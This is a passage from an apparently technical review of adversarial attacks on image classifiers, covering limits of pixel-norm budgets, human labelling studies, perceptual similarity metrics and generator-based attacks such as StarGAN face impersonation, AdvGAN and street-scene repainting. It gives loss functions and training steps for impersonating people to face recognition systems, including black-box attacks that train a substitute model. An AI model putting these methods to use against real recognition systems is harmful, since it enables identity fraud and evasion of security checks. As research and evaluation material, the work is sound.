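$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : x+\delta \in \mathcal{O},\; o(x+\delta) \ne o(x)\}.$$

If a harmless change to the same image, such as a recolouring, is larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$, no choice of budget rules out every error. A model trained for a budget below $\epsilon^*(x)$ may still fail on the recolouring. If the budget is above $\epsilon^*(x)$, a model that meets it has to keep the old label for at least one altered image that people label differently.

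Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the only dataset that then had models robust to large perturbations. To alter a 1, for example, their program rotated, shifted and resized training images of 7s and 4s to find a close match. It then moved each pixel of the 1 towards the match as far as the L-infinity limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with untouched digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original.

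At a budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of images and the hand edits on 26%. At 0.4, these success rates rose to 37% and 88%. Another version of the program, which tried to change as few pixels as possible, succeeded on 55% and changed an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels in those images.

On the images that people had relabelled at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave the same label as people 33% of the time. The model that Mądry and colleagues had trained for exactly this budget never did. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models for increasingly large budgets. Each increase made the models withstand ordinary attacks better but match people's labels less often.

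They also tried a model that labels at least 87% of MNIST test images correctly with a certified radius of 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that radius, the model gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time on those images, and 12% of the time on the hand-made ones. The certificate is still valid, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, and in many of these images the right answer had changed.

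### Do people change their minds within realistic budgets?

A budget of 0.4 is very large, and MNIST digits are unusually simple. Sharif and colleagues also tested colour photographs in three online studies with 399 participants. They asked whether closeness in an Lp norm is necessary or sufficient for two images to look alike. The shifted dog and horse already show that it isn't necessary. To test sufficiency, they showed one group unaltered images, a second group images altered to fool only a network, and a third group images altered by about the same distance to fool people too. Everyone chose from ten labels, and the table gives the average share of correct answers.

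| Norm, dataset and distance | Unaltered | Made to fool a network | Made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Closeness at these thresholds is therefore not sufficient either. But the thresholds were high. An L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and an 8/255 perturbation can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most about 1.7 in L2. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that fooling people may be impossible at lower thresholds. They also measured similarity indirectly, by whether people chose the same category, which would miss changes that people noticed but didn't affect their answer.

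At 8/255, the problem is smaller but still occurs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 model that withstood a standard set of attacks on 73.71% of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that fooled it. An image counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. One example was originally an image of a horse, but people no longer saw a horse in it.

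Three raters from the research team is a very small sample, but a much larger study supports the same conclusion. Gaziv and colleagues altered animal photographs using attacks on adversarially trained networks, with an L2 budget of 30. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories. About 90% of their answers did not match the original category. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. Attacks of the same size on an ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers.

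The study shows that L2 distance can rank a change that preserves an image's meaning as larger than one that changes what people report seeing. If a dog's coat fills a fifth of a photograph, recolouring it by 0.4 moves the image by 69 and leaves a dog, whereas a carefully chosen perturbation of 30, the study's budget, would make most people report some other animal. The study doesn't show that people are fooled at the usual budget, because 30 is well above the 12 that an 8/255 perturbation can reach at this image size.

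Both studies also suggest that the assumption about labels becomes less reliable as defences improve. An attack on an undefended network can succeed with patterns that mean nothing to people. Once training has made the network ignore those patterns, the attack has to change something people see too.

### From a ball of pixels to a generator's range

A translation network can change thousands of pixel values by large amounts and still leave an image's meaning intact because it changes them together, in patterns it learned from photographs. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 can change each of the 150,528 values in our photograph independently, but only by about 0.03.

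Let $G(x,a)$ be the output for an image $x$ and a short list of attribute settings $a$, such as hair colour and age. The attacker's problem changes from a search over $\delta$ to

$$\max_a \; L(\theta, G(x,a), y).$$

If the attacker adjusts one setting $a_i$ by a small amount $\Delta$, the picture changes by roughly

$$\frac{\partial G(x,a)}{\partial a_i}\,\Delta.$$

The derivative of the output image with respect to a setting $a_i$ is a pattern the size of the image. If $a_i$ controls hair colour and the network has learned it well, the pattern is strong on the hair and close to zero on the eyes and the background. The classifier's gradient still guides the search, but it only determines how much of each pattern to use. The search can't add a speckle to the cheek unless one of the settings produces speckles.

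Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) argue in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* that the range of such a network approximates the set of meaningful changes to the input image. The network then serves the same purpose as projection in PGD, keeping the result within the permitted set whatever settings the attacker tries. That set has few dimensions; one of the generators they used has 13 attributes.

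The argument holds only if the network reproduces everything that should stay the same and can change each attribute separately. StarGAN's three losses encourage both.

A network can recolour much of an image and still leave it looking natural. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) used a network that colours black-and-white photographs. It takes the brightness of each pixel and a few colour hints, then fills in the remaining colours. It had learned in training that colours usually stop at the edges of objects and vary smoothly within them. The researchers changed the hints and their positions but not the network. A single hint could recolour an entire umbrella without the fine-grained noise that a pixel attack produces.

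### Where the range goes wrong

A real generator meets the two conditions only approximately. Joshi and colleagues write that attributes "cannot be perfectly decoupled". For example, grey hair and wrinkles tend to occur together in photographs, so a network that adds grey hair might also add wrinkles. A translation network can also hide faint signals in its output, and these signals, rather than the visible edit, may fool the classifier.

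The generator's range also contains bad images, and an attack may lead to them. A generator produces good pictures for settings like those used in training, but nothing keeps a search near those settings if its only objective is to raise the classifier's loss. Strange pictures may well be the easiest way to cause an error.

In Bhattad and colleagues' experiments, how natural the colours looked depended on how much freedom the attack had. Letting it alter the colouring network's weights made errors easiest to find but made the colours unrealistic. One picture of a car ended up with a blue road, and the classifier labelled it as a tench, a kind of fish, although the car was still plainly visible. With 500 hints fixing the original colours, it was hard to match them and still fool the classifier, and the results often looked unnatural. Bhattad and colleagues settled on 50 hints.

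They also had to decide which objects could safely change colour. An umbrella can be almost any colour, but a road is usually grey. The colouring network estimates a probability for each possible colour at each pixel, so they placed hints with the original colours where the network was most certain. Choosing regions this way takes account of the image's meaning, which a pixel norm cannot do, but it relies on the network having learned which colours are normal.

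### Better measures of similarity

Another response is to keep a budget but measure distance differently. The structural similarity index (SSIM), an older alternative to Lp norms, compares statistics of small regions and gives identical images a score of 1. Sharif and colleagues found that it can score an image too low when the meaning is unchanged and too high when the meaning has changed. The slightly transformed horse scored only 0.36. A photograph in which they had replaced the actress Judi Dench's face with the actor Daniel Craig's scored 0.95 against the original, while the original with some added noise scored 0.87. An attacker who used SSIM to check that a face still showed the same person would therefore have preferred the swapped face to the noisy original.

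Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, has become the most familiar learned measure. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built it from the internal outputs of an image classifier. Those outputs respond to edges, textures and parts of objects, so they can register structure that a comparison of separate pixels misses. To compare two images, one runs both through the classifier, scales the outputs at each position to length one, and adds up the weighted differences:

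$$d(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot \big(\hat g_l(x)_{hw} - \hat g_l(x')_{hw}\big)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $\hat g_l$ is the scaled output of layer $l$, which has $H_l$ by $W_l$ positions, and $w_l$ contains weights fitted to human judgements. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 of these judgements, mostly by showing people a small patch of an image with two distorted versions and asking which was closer to the original. Features from trained networks matched people's choices far better than L2 or SSIM did. Blur, for example, is obvious to people but causes only a small L2 change.

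LPIPS measures appearance rather than meaning. Zhang and colleagues used patches of 64 by 64 pixels partly to keep the content of the whole scene from influencing people's similarity judgments. They also note that similarity depends on context, since a red circle resembles a red square in color and a blue circle in shape. Changing a person's hair from blond to brown alters how they look, so it should increase the LPIPS distance. A high LPIPS distance is therefore weak evidence that a translated face shows a different person.

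Small LPIPS scores also need careful interpretation. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 for an attack with a budget of 8/255, compared with 0.074 for a harmless two-pixel crop and resize and 0.006 for saving the image as a high-quality JPEG. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) treats a lower score as evidence of less measured distortion, but not as evidence that people can't see the change. *CLPIPS* (2026) reports that existing measures agree only moderately with human rankings of images regenerated from text prompts.

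Because LPIPS uses a neural network, it is also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took 12,227 cases in which everyone agreed which of two distorted images was closer to the original, then added imperceptible perturbations to the closer image until the measure scored the other one as closer. All the measures they tested were vulnerable, including LPIPS and SSIM. *R-LPIPS* (2023) proposes a version of LPIPS designed to resist such attacks. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025) adds that learned measures reveal little about which features drive their scores, so it is hard to tell why one has failed.

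Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect measure of distance between images is as hard as solving the classification problem itself. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for any image, every image with the same true label is closer than every image with a different one. With such a distance, one could build a perfect classifier by storing one example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier would yield an aligned distance, which is 0 if two images get the same label and 1 otherwise. An imperfect measure can still be useful, and *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS instead of the norm to define attacks and train against them.

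### The case for keeping norm bounds

Researchers still use pixel norms widely, as *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) observes, even though their relation to human perception is not straightforward. One good reason is that anyone can confirm that an attack stayed within a limit such as 8/255 by subtracting the two images and finding the largest difference. The check requires no human raters and no neural network that the attacker might have fooled.

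Robustness to perturbations within a small enough budget is also a reasonable minimum requirement for a classifier. Gilmer and colleagues, despite their criticism, agree that images with sufficiently small Lp perturbations are indistinguishable from the originals. If nobody can see a change, a classifier that was right before it should be right after it, whatever the application. This argument holds only for budgets below $\epsilon^*(x)$, so the results on MNIST at 0.3 and 0.4 are a reason to choose budgets carefully rather than abandon them.

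Classifiers don't yet meet this requirement even on small photographs. The best models label almost all unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but Bartoldson and colleagues reached only 73.71% under attack in 2024. They estimated that matching human performance with the same methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

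They also proposed repairing the test without giving up the norm, by having people look at the altered images and removing those that no longer fit their labels. Without the 727 invalid images, their model's score rose to 79.49%, and their estimate for the average person rose from 90.46% to 96.46%.

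## How is a translation network trained to produce adversarial images?

Kakizaki and Yoshida added a fourth loss to StarGAN's three, which are for realism, the requested property and the round trip. The fourth is the only one that involves a face recognition model.

### The fourth loss

The model under attack assigns every face to one person on a fixed list. Let $z_i(x)$ be its logit for person $i$, and let $t$ be the target, the person whose name the attacker wants the model to give. The fourth loss is

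$$\mathcal{L}_{tar} = \mathbb{E}_{x,c}\Big[\max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(G(x,c)) - z_t(G(x,c)),\; \kappa\Big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the highest logit among everyone except the target, so the difference measures how far the target's logit falls below it. The constant $\kappa$, which Kakizaki and Yoshida set to −0.3, sets a lower bound on the loss.

Suppose that, for one translated face, the target class's logit is 2.1 and the highest logit of any other class is 4.0. The loss is the difference, 1.9, and training can reduce it by raising the target's logit or lowering the other. Later in training, the same photograph might give logits of 5.0 and 4.0. The difference is now −1.0, but the loss is −0.3, because it stops falling once the target's logit is 0.3 higher than the other. From then on, only StarGAN's original losses affect how the generator translates this face.

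A lead of 0.3 is small. If all other classes had negligible probability, softmax would give the target class 57% and the runner-up 43%. Carlini and Wagner, who had used a similar loss for pixel attacks, required larger leads when they wanted adversarial examples to transfer to other models.

The floor also stops easy faces from making up for hard ones. Suppose the target is 1.9 behind on one translated face and 5 ahead on another. Without the floor, the average loss would be −1.55, which looks like success even though one attack has failed. With the floor, the average is 0.8, and training continues to work on the face that failed.

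The generator minimises all four losses together:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}\,\mathcal{L}_{cls} + \lambda_{rec}\,\mathcal{L}_{rec} + \lambda_{tar}\,\mathcal{L}_{tar}.$$

The weights $\lambda_{cls} = 1$ and $\lambda_{rec} = 10$ come from StarGAN. Kakizaki and Yoshida set $\lambda_{tar}$ to 0.2 when the recognition model distinguished between 10 people and to 0.5 when it distinguished between 100. In the example, the fourth loss would therefore add 0.38 to the total at first and subtract 0.06 once the attack worked. The discriminator trains exactly as in StarGAN.

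One update of the generator goes like this:

1. Take a batch of photographs and choose a domain label for each, such as blond hair.
2. Translate the photographs and compute StarGAN's three losses.
3. Run the translated faces through the recognition model and compute the fourth loss from its logits.
4. Add up the weighted losses and adjust the generator's weights to lower the total.

The gradient in the last step passes back through the recognition model to the image and then to the generator, so the attack needs white-box access during training. The recognition model's weights never change.

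### One generator for each target

The generator takes the domain label as an input, so one network can add blond hair, makeup or glasses. The target person appears only in the fourth loss, so training fixes the target in the generator's weights, and an attacker who wants to impersonate somebody else has to train another generator. Kakizaki and Yoshida trained ten generators for the ten-person model, one for each person. For the 100-person model, they chose five targets at random.

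Training takes the most computation. It ran for 300,000 rounds in the smaller case and 500,000 in the larger one. The paper calls these rounds epochs, which normally means full passes through the data, but each is presumably a single batch of 32 photographs. If so, the smaller run would have processed about 9.6 million photographs, counting repeats.

Once the generator is trained, attacking with a new photograph takes a single forward pass. The attacker doesn't need gradients or any further access to the recognition model. PGD, by contrast, starts a new search for every image and computes a gradient at every step. The generator doesn't need a new search because it has learned, from the training photographs, a general way of changing faces that usually works on new ones.

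A single pass is faster, but it can't keep adjusting an image that fails to fool the model, as a search can. The attacker can still try a different change, such as adding glasses if blond hair fails.

### The 2019 results

The photographs came from CelebA, which StarGAN's developers had also used. Kakizaki and Yoshida picked 10 people at random for one experiment and 100 for another. They used 20 photographs of each person to train the recognition models and the rest to test them.

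They built those models on two publicly available networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, which other researchers had trained on large collections of faces. Each network turns a face into a descriptor, a list of numbers that should be similar for two photographs of the same person. Kakizaki and Yoshida added a final layer that turns the descriptor into one logit per name. The finished models classified 95% to 100% of unaltered test photographs correctly.

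CelebA's labels allow 40 kinds of translation, but the experiments used only hair colour (black or blond), heavy makeup and glasses. Kakizaki and Yoshida ruled out rotating or distorting the image because a person could not present a rotated face at passport control.

The table gives the average attack success rates for the 100-person models, with VGG16 first and ResNet50 second in each cell.

| What the attacker can use | Hair colour | Makeup | Glasses |
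|---|---|---|---|
| The target model's weights | 98%, 96% | 98%, 96% | 96%, 86% |
| Only the other recognition model | 32%, 28% | 30%, 33% | 38%, 36% |
| The target model's outputs | 89%, 73% | 82%, 69% | 84%, 71% |

With white-box access, the averages for the ten-person models were slightly lower, ranging from 83% to 95%. The attack on the larger models also gave the fourth loss more weight and trained for longer, so these results don't show that a longer list of people makes a model easier to fool.

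Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the target. When the generators added glasses to fool the 100-person ResNet50, the success rate was 97% for the easiest of the five targets and 50% for the hardest. Some people are evidently much easier to impersonate than others, but five targets are too few to estimate how common the hard ones are.

An attack counts as a success here if the model identified the picture as the target, whether or not the picture still showed the original person. Most of the paid workers whom Kakizaki and Yoshida asked said that it still did.

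### Attacking without the weights

The middle row of the table shows transfer between the two recognition models. Across both list sizes, 22% to 38% of the attacks worked. Even this may be optimistic for a real attack, since the final layers of both models were trained on the same photographs of the same people. An attacker facing an unknown company's system wouldn't have its training photographs.

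The attacks in the bottom row did much better because the attacker could send faces to the target model and read its outputs. Kakizaki and Yoshida used those outputs to train a substitute, a second model that imitates the target and whose weights the attacker does have. Let $b$ be the target model, $\hat\phi$ the substitute and $H$ the cross-entropy between their outputs. Training alternates between two steps:

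1. Hold the generator fixed and train the substitute to match the target on original and translated faces, by minimising
$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[H(\hat\phi(x), b(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x,c}\big[H(\hat\phi(G(x,c)), b(G(x,c)))\big].$$
2. Hold the substitute fixed and train the generator against it with the four losses, as in the white-box attack.

The second term in the formula matters most. A substitute trained only on ordinary photographs may match the target's outputs on those but not on adversarial images, and a generator trained against it will learn to exploit errors that only the substitute makes. Sending the translated faces to the target exposes these errors, and the next round of training corrects them.

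This attack needs a very large number of queries. Kakizaki and Yoshida trained for 200,000 rounds. If each round sent one batch of 32 translated faces to the target, training took 6.4 million queries, which a commercial service might well notice or block. Kakizaki and Yoshida tested the method only on the 100-person models because they lacked time.

### The same kind of network with a norm bound

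The alternating method comes from AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues introduced a year earlier in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018). To measure how much the second term helps, they attacked a ResNet on CIFAR-10 through a substitute. The attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time when the substitute had learned only from ordinary images, and 78.5% of the time when it also learned from the generator's current images.

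AdvGAN's generator is an image-to-image network much like those in pix2pix and CycleGAN. It takes a photograph $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$, which the attacker adds to the photograph. A discriminator compares $x + G(x)$ with real images, and a margin loss with $\kappa = 0$ steers the result towards the wrong label, stopping as soon as the target class draws level. There is also a loss that StarGAN doesn't have:

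$$\mathcal{L}_{hinge} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0,\; \|G(x)\|_2 - c)\big].$$

$c$ is a limit that the attacker chooses, not a domain label. With a limit of 3, a perturbation of L2 size 2 adds no penalty, while one of size 5 adds a penalty of 2. Perturbations can still exceed the limit during training if this reduces the other losses by more than the penalty, so Xiao and colleagues also enforced strict L-infinity bounds in their tests, of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10. AdvGAN's images are therefore norm-bounded adversarial examples, even though a translation network made them.

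The two attacks differ in whether they limit the size of the change to the photograph, not in their architecture. An unrestricted attack has no such limit, either in training or on the final image. Any translated face equals the original photograph plus some difference, so a network that outputs differences could in principle turn brown hair blond if nothing penalised the size of the change. Conversely, limiting each pixel of a face from Kakizaki and Yoshida's generator to within 8/255 of the original would produce a norm-bounded perturbation and remove most of the blond.

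Because AdvGAN limits the size of its perturbations, a defence built for bounded perturbations mostly held against it. The MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand perturbations of up to 0.3 still labelled 88.93% of images correctly under AdvGAN's attack, compared with 93.79% under PGD with the same margin loss.

Speed is one reason for attackers to train a generator. Once trained, AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in less than a hundredth of a second. The fast gradient sign method took 0.06 seconds, and a method that optimises each image separately took more than three hours. These times exclude the generator's training.

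The discriminator improved AdvGAN's success rate as well as the look of its images. On MNIST, with the same pixel budget, the full method succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 91.1% when Xiao and colleagues removed the discriminator's loss. They suggest that images closer to real ones may make better attacks.

### Repainting street scenes

Translation attacks also work on segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a scene as road, car, tree and so on. Shen's master's thesis at Purdue University, *Unrestricted Controllable Attacks for Segmentation Neural Networks*, describes one called AdvDRIT. It builds on disentangled translation, in which a network encodes a scene's layout separately from its appearance (colours, textures and lighting), so an attack can change the appearance without changing the layout.

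The thesis tests AdvDRIT on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes, and ADE20K, which covers many indoor and outdoor scenes. It reports a 38% improvement in attack success rate over other methods, including PGD. It also reports that AdvDRIT produces better images than pix2pix, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images.

Shen, Mao and colleagues, in *Fooling Semantic Segmentation in One Step via Manipulating Nuisance Factors*, give fuller results for a related attack on the same two collections. Their generator creates a new image of the scene from its label map, using a latent code taken from the original photograph to set the colours and lighting. An added loss trains the generator to make the segmentation network's predicted labels as wrong as possible. Because the image is generated from the label map, the map also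 supplies its true labels, provided that the generator draws a road where the map has a road.

They counted an attack as successful only if the network mislabelled more than 95% of an image's pixels:

| Attack | Cityscapes | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on real photographs, budget of 8 levels | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| PGD on repainted scenes, budget of 8 levels | 43.4% | 24.2% |
| Repainting with the added loss | 84.4% | 57.7% |

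The middle row is a control in which the generator had no adversarial training and PGD's small perturbation was the only adversarial change. The success rate was still about twice as high as on real photographs. Part of the advantage over ordinary PGD therefore comes from replacing the photograph with a generated image, which seems harder to segment, and the rest comes from the added loss.

The generator also had far more freedom than PGD. It could repaint the whole image, whereas PGD could change each value by at most 8 levels. When Shen and colleagues adapted AdvGAN to the same task with an 8-level limit, it succeeded on none of the Cityscapes images, or on 7.8% after they greatly increased the weight of its attack loss. So using a trained generator isn't enough to succeed within a small limit. Houdini, an attack designed for segmentation, did reach 80.4% within 8 levels, by taking 40 seconds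 over each image.

The repainting attack took a quarter of a second per Cityscapes image. Shen and colleagues argue that this speed would matter against a moving car, which may be gone before a slower attack finishes. An attacker would still need a way to replace the images between the camera and the network.

### From naming people to matching faces

Kakizaki and Yoshida used recognition models that had to assign every face to someone on a fixed list, with no option for a stranger. Their loss depends only on differences between logits, so a target logit of −5 against a rival's −6 counts the same as 5 against 4. The translated face may therefore bear little resemblance to the target, as long as it resembles everyone else on the list even less.

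Many face recognition systems check whether two photographs show the same person. They compute a descriptor vector for each face, measure the cosine similarity between the vectors (1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles) and accept the match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. To impersonate someone, an attacker has to exceed that threshold, even if the face already resembles that person more than anyone else.

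The closest successor to Kakizaki and Yoshida's method attacks systems of this kind. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Facial Privacy*, trained a network called AMT-GAN to copy makeup from a reference photograph onto a face. Their users are people who want to post photographs without letting face recognition systems identify them. The attack loss replaces logits with cosine similarity and averages over $K$ recognition models:

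$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[1 - \cos\big(M_k(x_t),\; M_k(T(G(x,r)))\big)\Big].$$

$x_t$ is a photograph of the target person, $r$ is the makeup reference, and $M_k$ computes the $k$-th model's descriptor. $T$ sometimes resizes the image or adds noise, which weakens adversarial patterns that transfer poorly. Using several models also discourages such patterns, because a pattern that works on only one model does little to lower the average. As in the 2019 method, the target is part of the loss, so each new target needs a new generator.

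Hu and colleagues also found that the attack conflicts with how translation networks learn, which involves translating an image and then translating it back. Suppose StarGAN's generator receives a face with the label "black hair". If the face is an ordinary photograph, the attack loss favours an output that the recognition model classifies as the target. If the face is a blond version that the generator made from a photograph of someone with black hair, the reconstruction loss favours the original photograph, which the recognition model labels correctly. The generator therefore has to treat the two cases differently. According to Hu and colleagues, the adversarial changes also make it harder for the generator to translate its own output back, so the result can be far from the original.

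Their solution was a further network, $H$, which removes the adversarial effect from an image but keeps its appearance. The round trip passes through it twice:

$$\big\|H(G(H(G(x,r)),x)) - x\big\|_1.$$

The generator now receives a face cleaned by $H$ when it translates the image back, so it doesn't have to undo its own attack. The attacker publishes $G(x,r)$, the image before it goes through $H$.

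### Tests on other face recognisers

*Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared AMT-GAN with newer methods on four recognition models. In each test, an attack could use three of the models and had to fool the fourth. On CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of CelebA, AMT-GAN averaged a 44.8% success rate, ranging from 16.6% against FaceNet to 76.9% against IRSE50. DiffAM, which applies makeup with a diffusion model, averaged 75.9%, and Flux-Guard, a text-guided face editor, averaged 86.5%.

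Newer methods often no longer produce each image in a single forward pass. *Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) reports an average success rate of 85.9%, but it fine-tunes a small add-on to a diffusion model for every pair of source and target faces, which takes about 88 seconds per image on a data-centre chip. Altering one photograph this way takes much less computation than training a generator for hundreds of thousands of rounds, but the generator is the better choice for thousands of photographs and one target.

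The reported success rates are probably too high. Wang and colleagues also tested unaltered photographs, and about 10% of them already matched the target person, with a rate of 23.1% on MobileFace. The thresholds were supposed to accept only 1% of pairs showing different people. The test used only four target identities, and one of them may look like many other people, but the thresholds are also a problem.

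Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found the same four values for these thresholds in ten of thirteen published methods, copied from paper to paper since 2021. Several of the methods feed whole photographs to the recogniser, and on such images the thresholds accept between 2.3% and 5.4% of pairs showing different people as matches. Correcting the thresholds more than halved two published impersonation results.

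Parlayıcı and colleagues found a second fault in how researchers prepare the images. A deployed system finds the face, lines up the eyes, nose and mouth with a template and crops the picture, but most published tests skip the alignment. Adding it cut the success rate of a standard pixel-noise attack from 54.8% to 24.3%, where success meant only that a recogniser failed to match a person to their own photograph. The attack lost 90% to 98% of its effect on three modern recognisers that it had not used.

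The main cause was alignment, which resamples the image and disturbs fine patterns more than broad ones. A change of hair colour should easily survive resampling, but any faint signals hidden in a translated face might not. Parlayıcı and colleagues found no clear drop for impersonation after correcting the thresholds, so their result for noise can't simply be applied to Kakizaki and Yoshida's faces. Nobody seems to have published a test of those 2019 generators on a current recogniser.

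Results on commercial services vary widely. In *SAP-DIFF* (2025), adversarial patches made against FaceNet alone succeeded 3.5% of the time on Face++, 6% on iFLYTEK and never on Aliyun. Attacks built against several models seem to do better. *Adv-CPG* (2025), a portrait generator, reports that its faces scored an average of about 77.5 out of 100 for similarity to their targets on Face++ and 63.0 on Aliyun. These scores don't measure how many of the faces a service would have accepted.

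Larger recognition models may also be harder to fool. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), 20 volunteers wore adversarial patterns on their faces. The patterns remained fairly effective against models based on FaceNet, but larger networks and vision transformers still recognised people with over 90% accuracy. Translated images might do better against the same models, because painted patterns have to work under changing light and camera angles and edited files don't.

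Avoiding recognition is a different task from impersonation because any failure to match counts as success. *AuraMask* (2026) describes visible photo filters trained against two recognition models, ArcFace and VGGFace2. The best filter reduced accuracy by an average of 93.9% across those two models and FaceNet, which was not used in training. The protection was weaker when both photographs in a pair had the same filter, so someone who already has a filtered picture of a person can use it to find others with that filter. Mixing several filters preserved more of the protection.

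## What changes when the network is left fixed and only its inputs are searched?

Kakizaki and Yoshida trained each generator for hundreds of thousands of rounds to impersonate one person, and had to start again for the next. An attacker can avoid this training by taking a translation network already trained for ordinary editing and keeping its weights fixed. The attacker then searches for inputs that make the network produce an image the target model gets wrong.

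With this approach, attacking a new target requires only a new search. The network was also never trained to fool a model, so its edits still follow what it learned from photographs. But, as with PGD, the attacker has to repeat the search for every picture and needs gradients from the target model or a substitute at each step.

Song and colleagues searched the latent codes of a fixed generator to make images from scratch. Editing a particular photograph requires choosing which values in the translator to search. The search may cover one value or more than 200,000, and success rates vary greatly with the choice.

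Hosseini and Poovendran's 2018 attack uses no network and adjusts only two numbers, the shifts in hue and saturation applied to the whole picture. With so little freedom, it rarely produced a wrong label chosen in advance, succeeding 1.2% of the time when Bhattad and colleagues tried it on ImageNet photographs.

### A few attribute settings

Joshi and colleagues searched the attribute settings of two face editors, Fader Networks and AttGAN. A Fader Network's encoder turns a face into a latent code, and training removes all information about the chosen attribute, such as glasses, from that code, so the decoder has to take the attribute from a separate setting that works like a slider. AttGAN instead uses a classifier to check that the edited face shows the requested attributes, much as StarGAN does.

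Let $z_t$ be the target model's score for class $t$, and let $y$ be the original label. The attack looks for settings $a$ that minimise

$$\max\Big(0,\; z_y(G(x,a)) - \max_{t \ne y} z_t(G(x,a))\Big).$$

The loss measures how far the original label is ahead of all others, and it reaches zero when another label draws level. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would push the image towards the correct label.) The search runs as follows:

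1. Translate the photograph with the current settings.
2. Run the result through the classifier and compute the loss.
3. Pass the gradient back through the classifier and the generator to the settings, and adjust them.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go back to step 1, up to a maximum number of rounds.

Joshi and colleagues kept each setting between −3 and 3 for the Fader Networks and between −1 and 1 for AttGAN. CelebA's labels only record whether an attribute is present or absent, so a Fader setting of 3 represents far more of the attribute than any training label does.

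The target model classified CelebA faces by gender. The paper gives the model's accuracy on unaltered test photographs as 99.7% in one place and 95.6% in another. The table shows its accuracy on 500 faces after the search, and after an attacker tried ten random settings and kept the result that was worst for the model. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| What the attacker could change | After the search | After ten random tries |
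|---|---|---|
| Fader Network, glasses | 52% | 89% |
| Fader Network, age | 35% | 96% |
| Fader Network, nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Fader Network, three attributes at once | 1% to 3% | 81% to 89% |
| Three Fader Networks in a row | 18% to 20% | 56% to 93% |
| AttGAN, five attributes | 70% | 33% |
| AttGAN, six attributes | 39% | 40% |

Editing more attributes strengthened the attack with both editors, but the number of attributes wasn't the only factor. Changing only the nose shape with a Fader Network fooled the classifier more often than changing six attributes with AttGAN, perhaps because the Fader settings had a wider range. With five AttGAN attributes, random guessing worked much better than gradient search, so AttGAN's range contained many images that fooled the classifier but that the search failed to find.

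The attack chained three networks to avoid training one network to separate several attributes. Each network changed one attribute and passed the face to the next, while the attack adjusted all the settings together. The faces were less sharp because each network added its own reconstruction errors.

Similar attacks on an age classifier were somewhat weaker, leaving it 7% to 28% accurate when the attacker could change three attributes. Joshi and colleagues also trained AttGAN on driving photographs labelled by time of day. In some of their examples, relighting a scene made a classifier label cars as traffic signs or trucks.

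These results are for fairly easy targets. A gender classifier has only two labels, so the attacker only has to cross one boundary. The researchers also didn't ask people whether the edited faces still had their original labels, an omission Fazlija and colleagues found in several papers on unrestricted attacks. People might well disagree about a face's gender after an attack has changed its nose, age and weight beyond the range of the training labels.

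The comparison with pixel attacks is harder to interpret. Joshi and colleagues gave those attacks an L-infinity budget equal to the largest change their three-attribute edits had made, which was 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, PGD to 26.2% and the fast gradient sign method to only 91.6%. But a budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale is enough to turn any picture plain grey, so PGD was probably badly tuned if it failed on a quarter of the images with a budget of 0.87.

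### A bound on what a few settings can do

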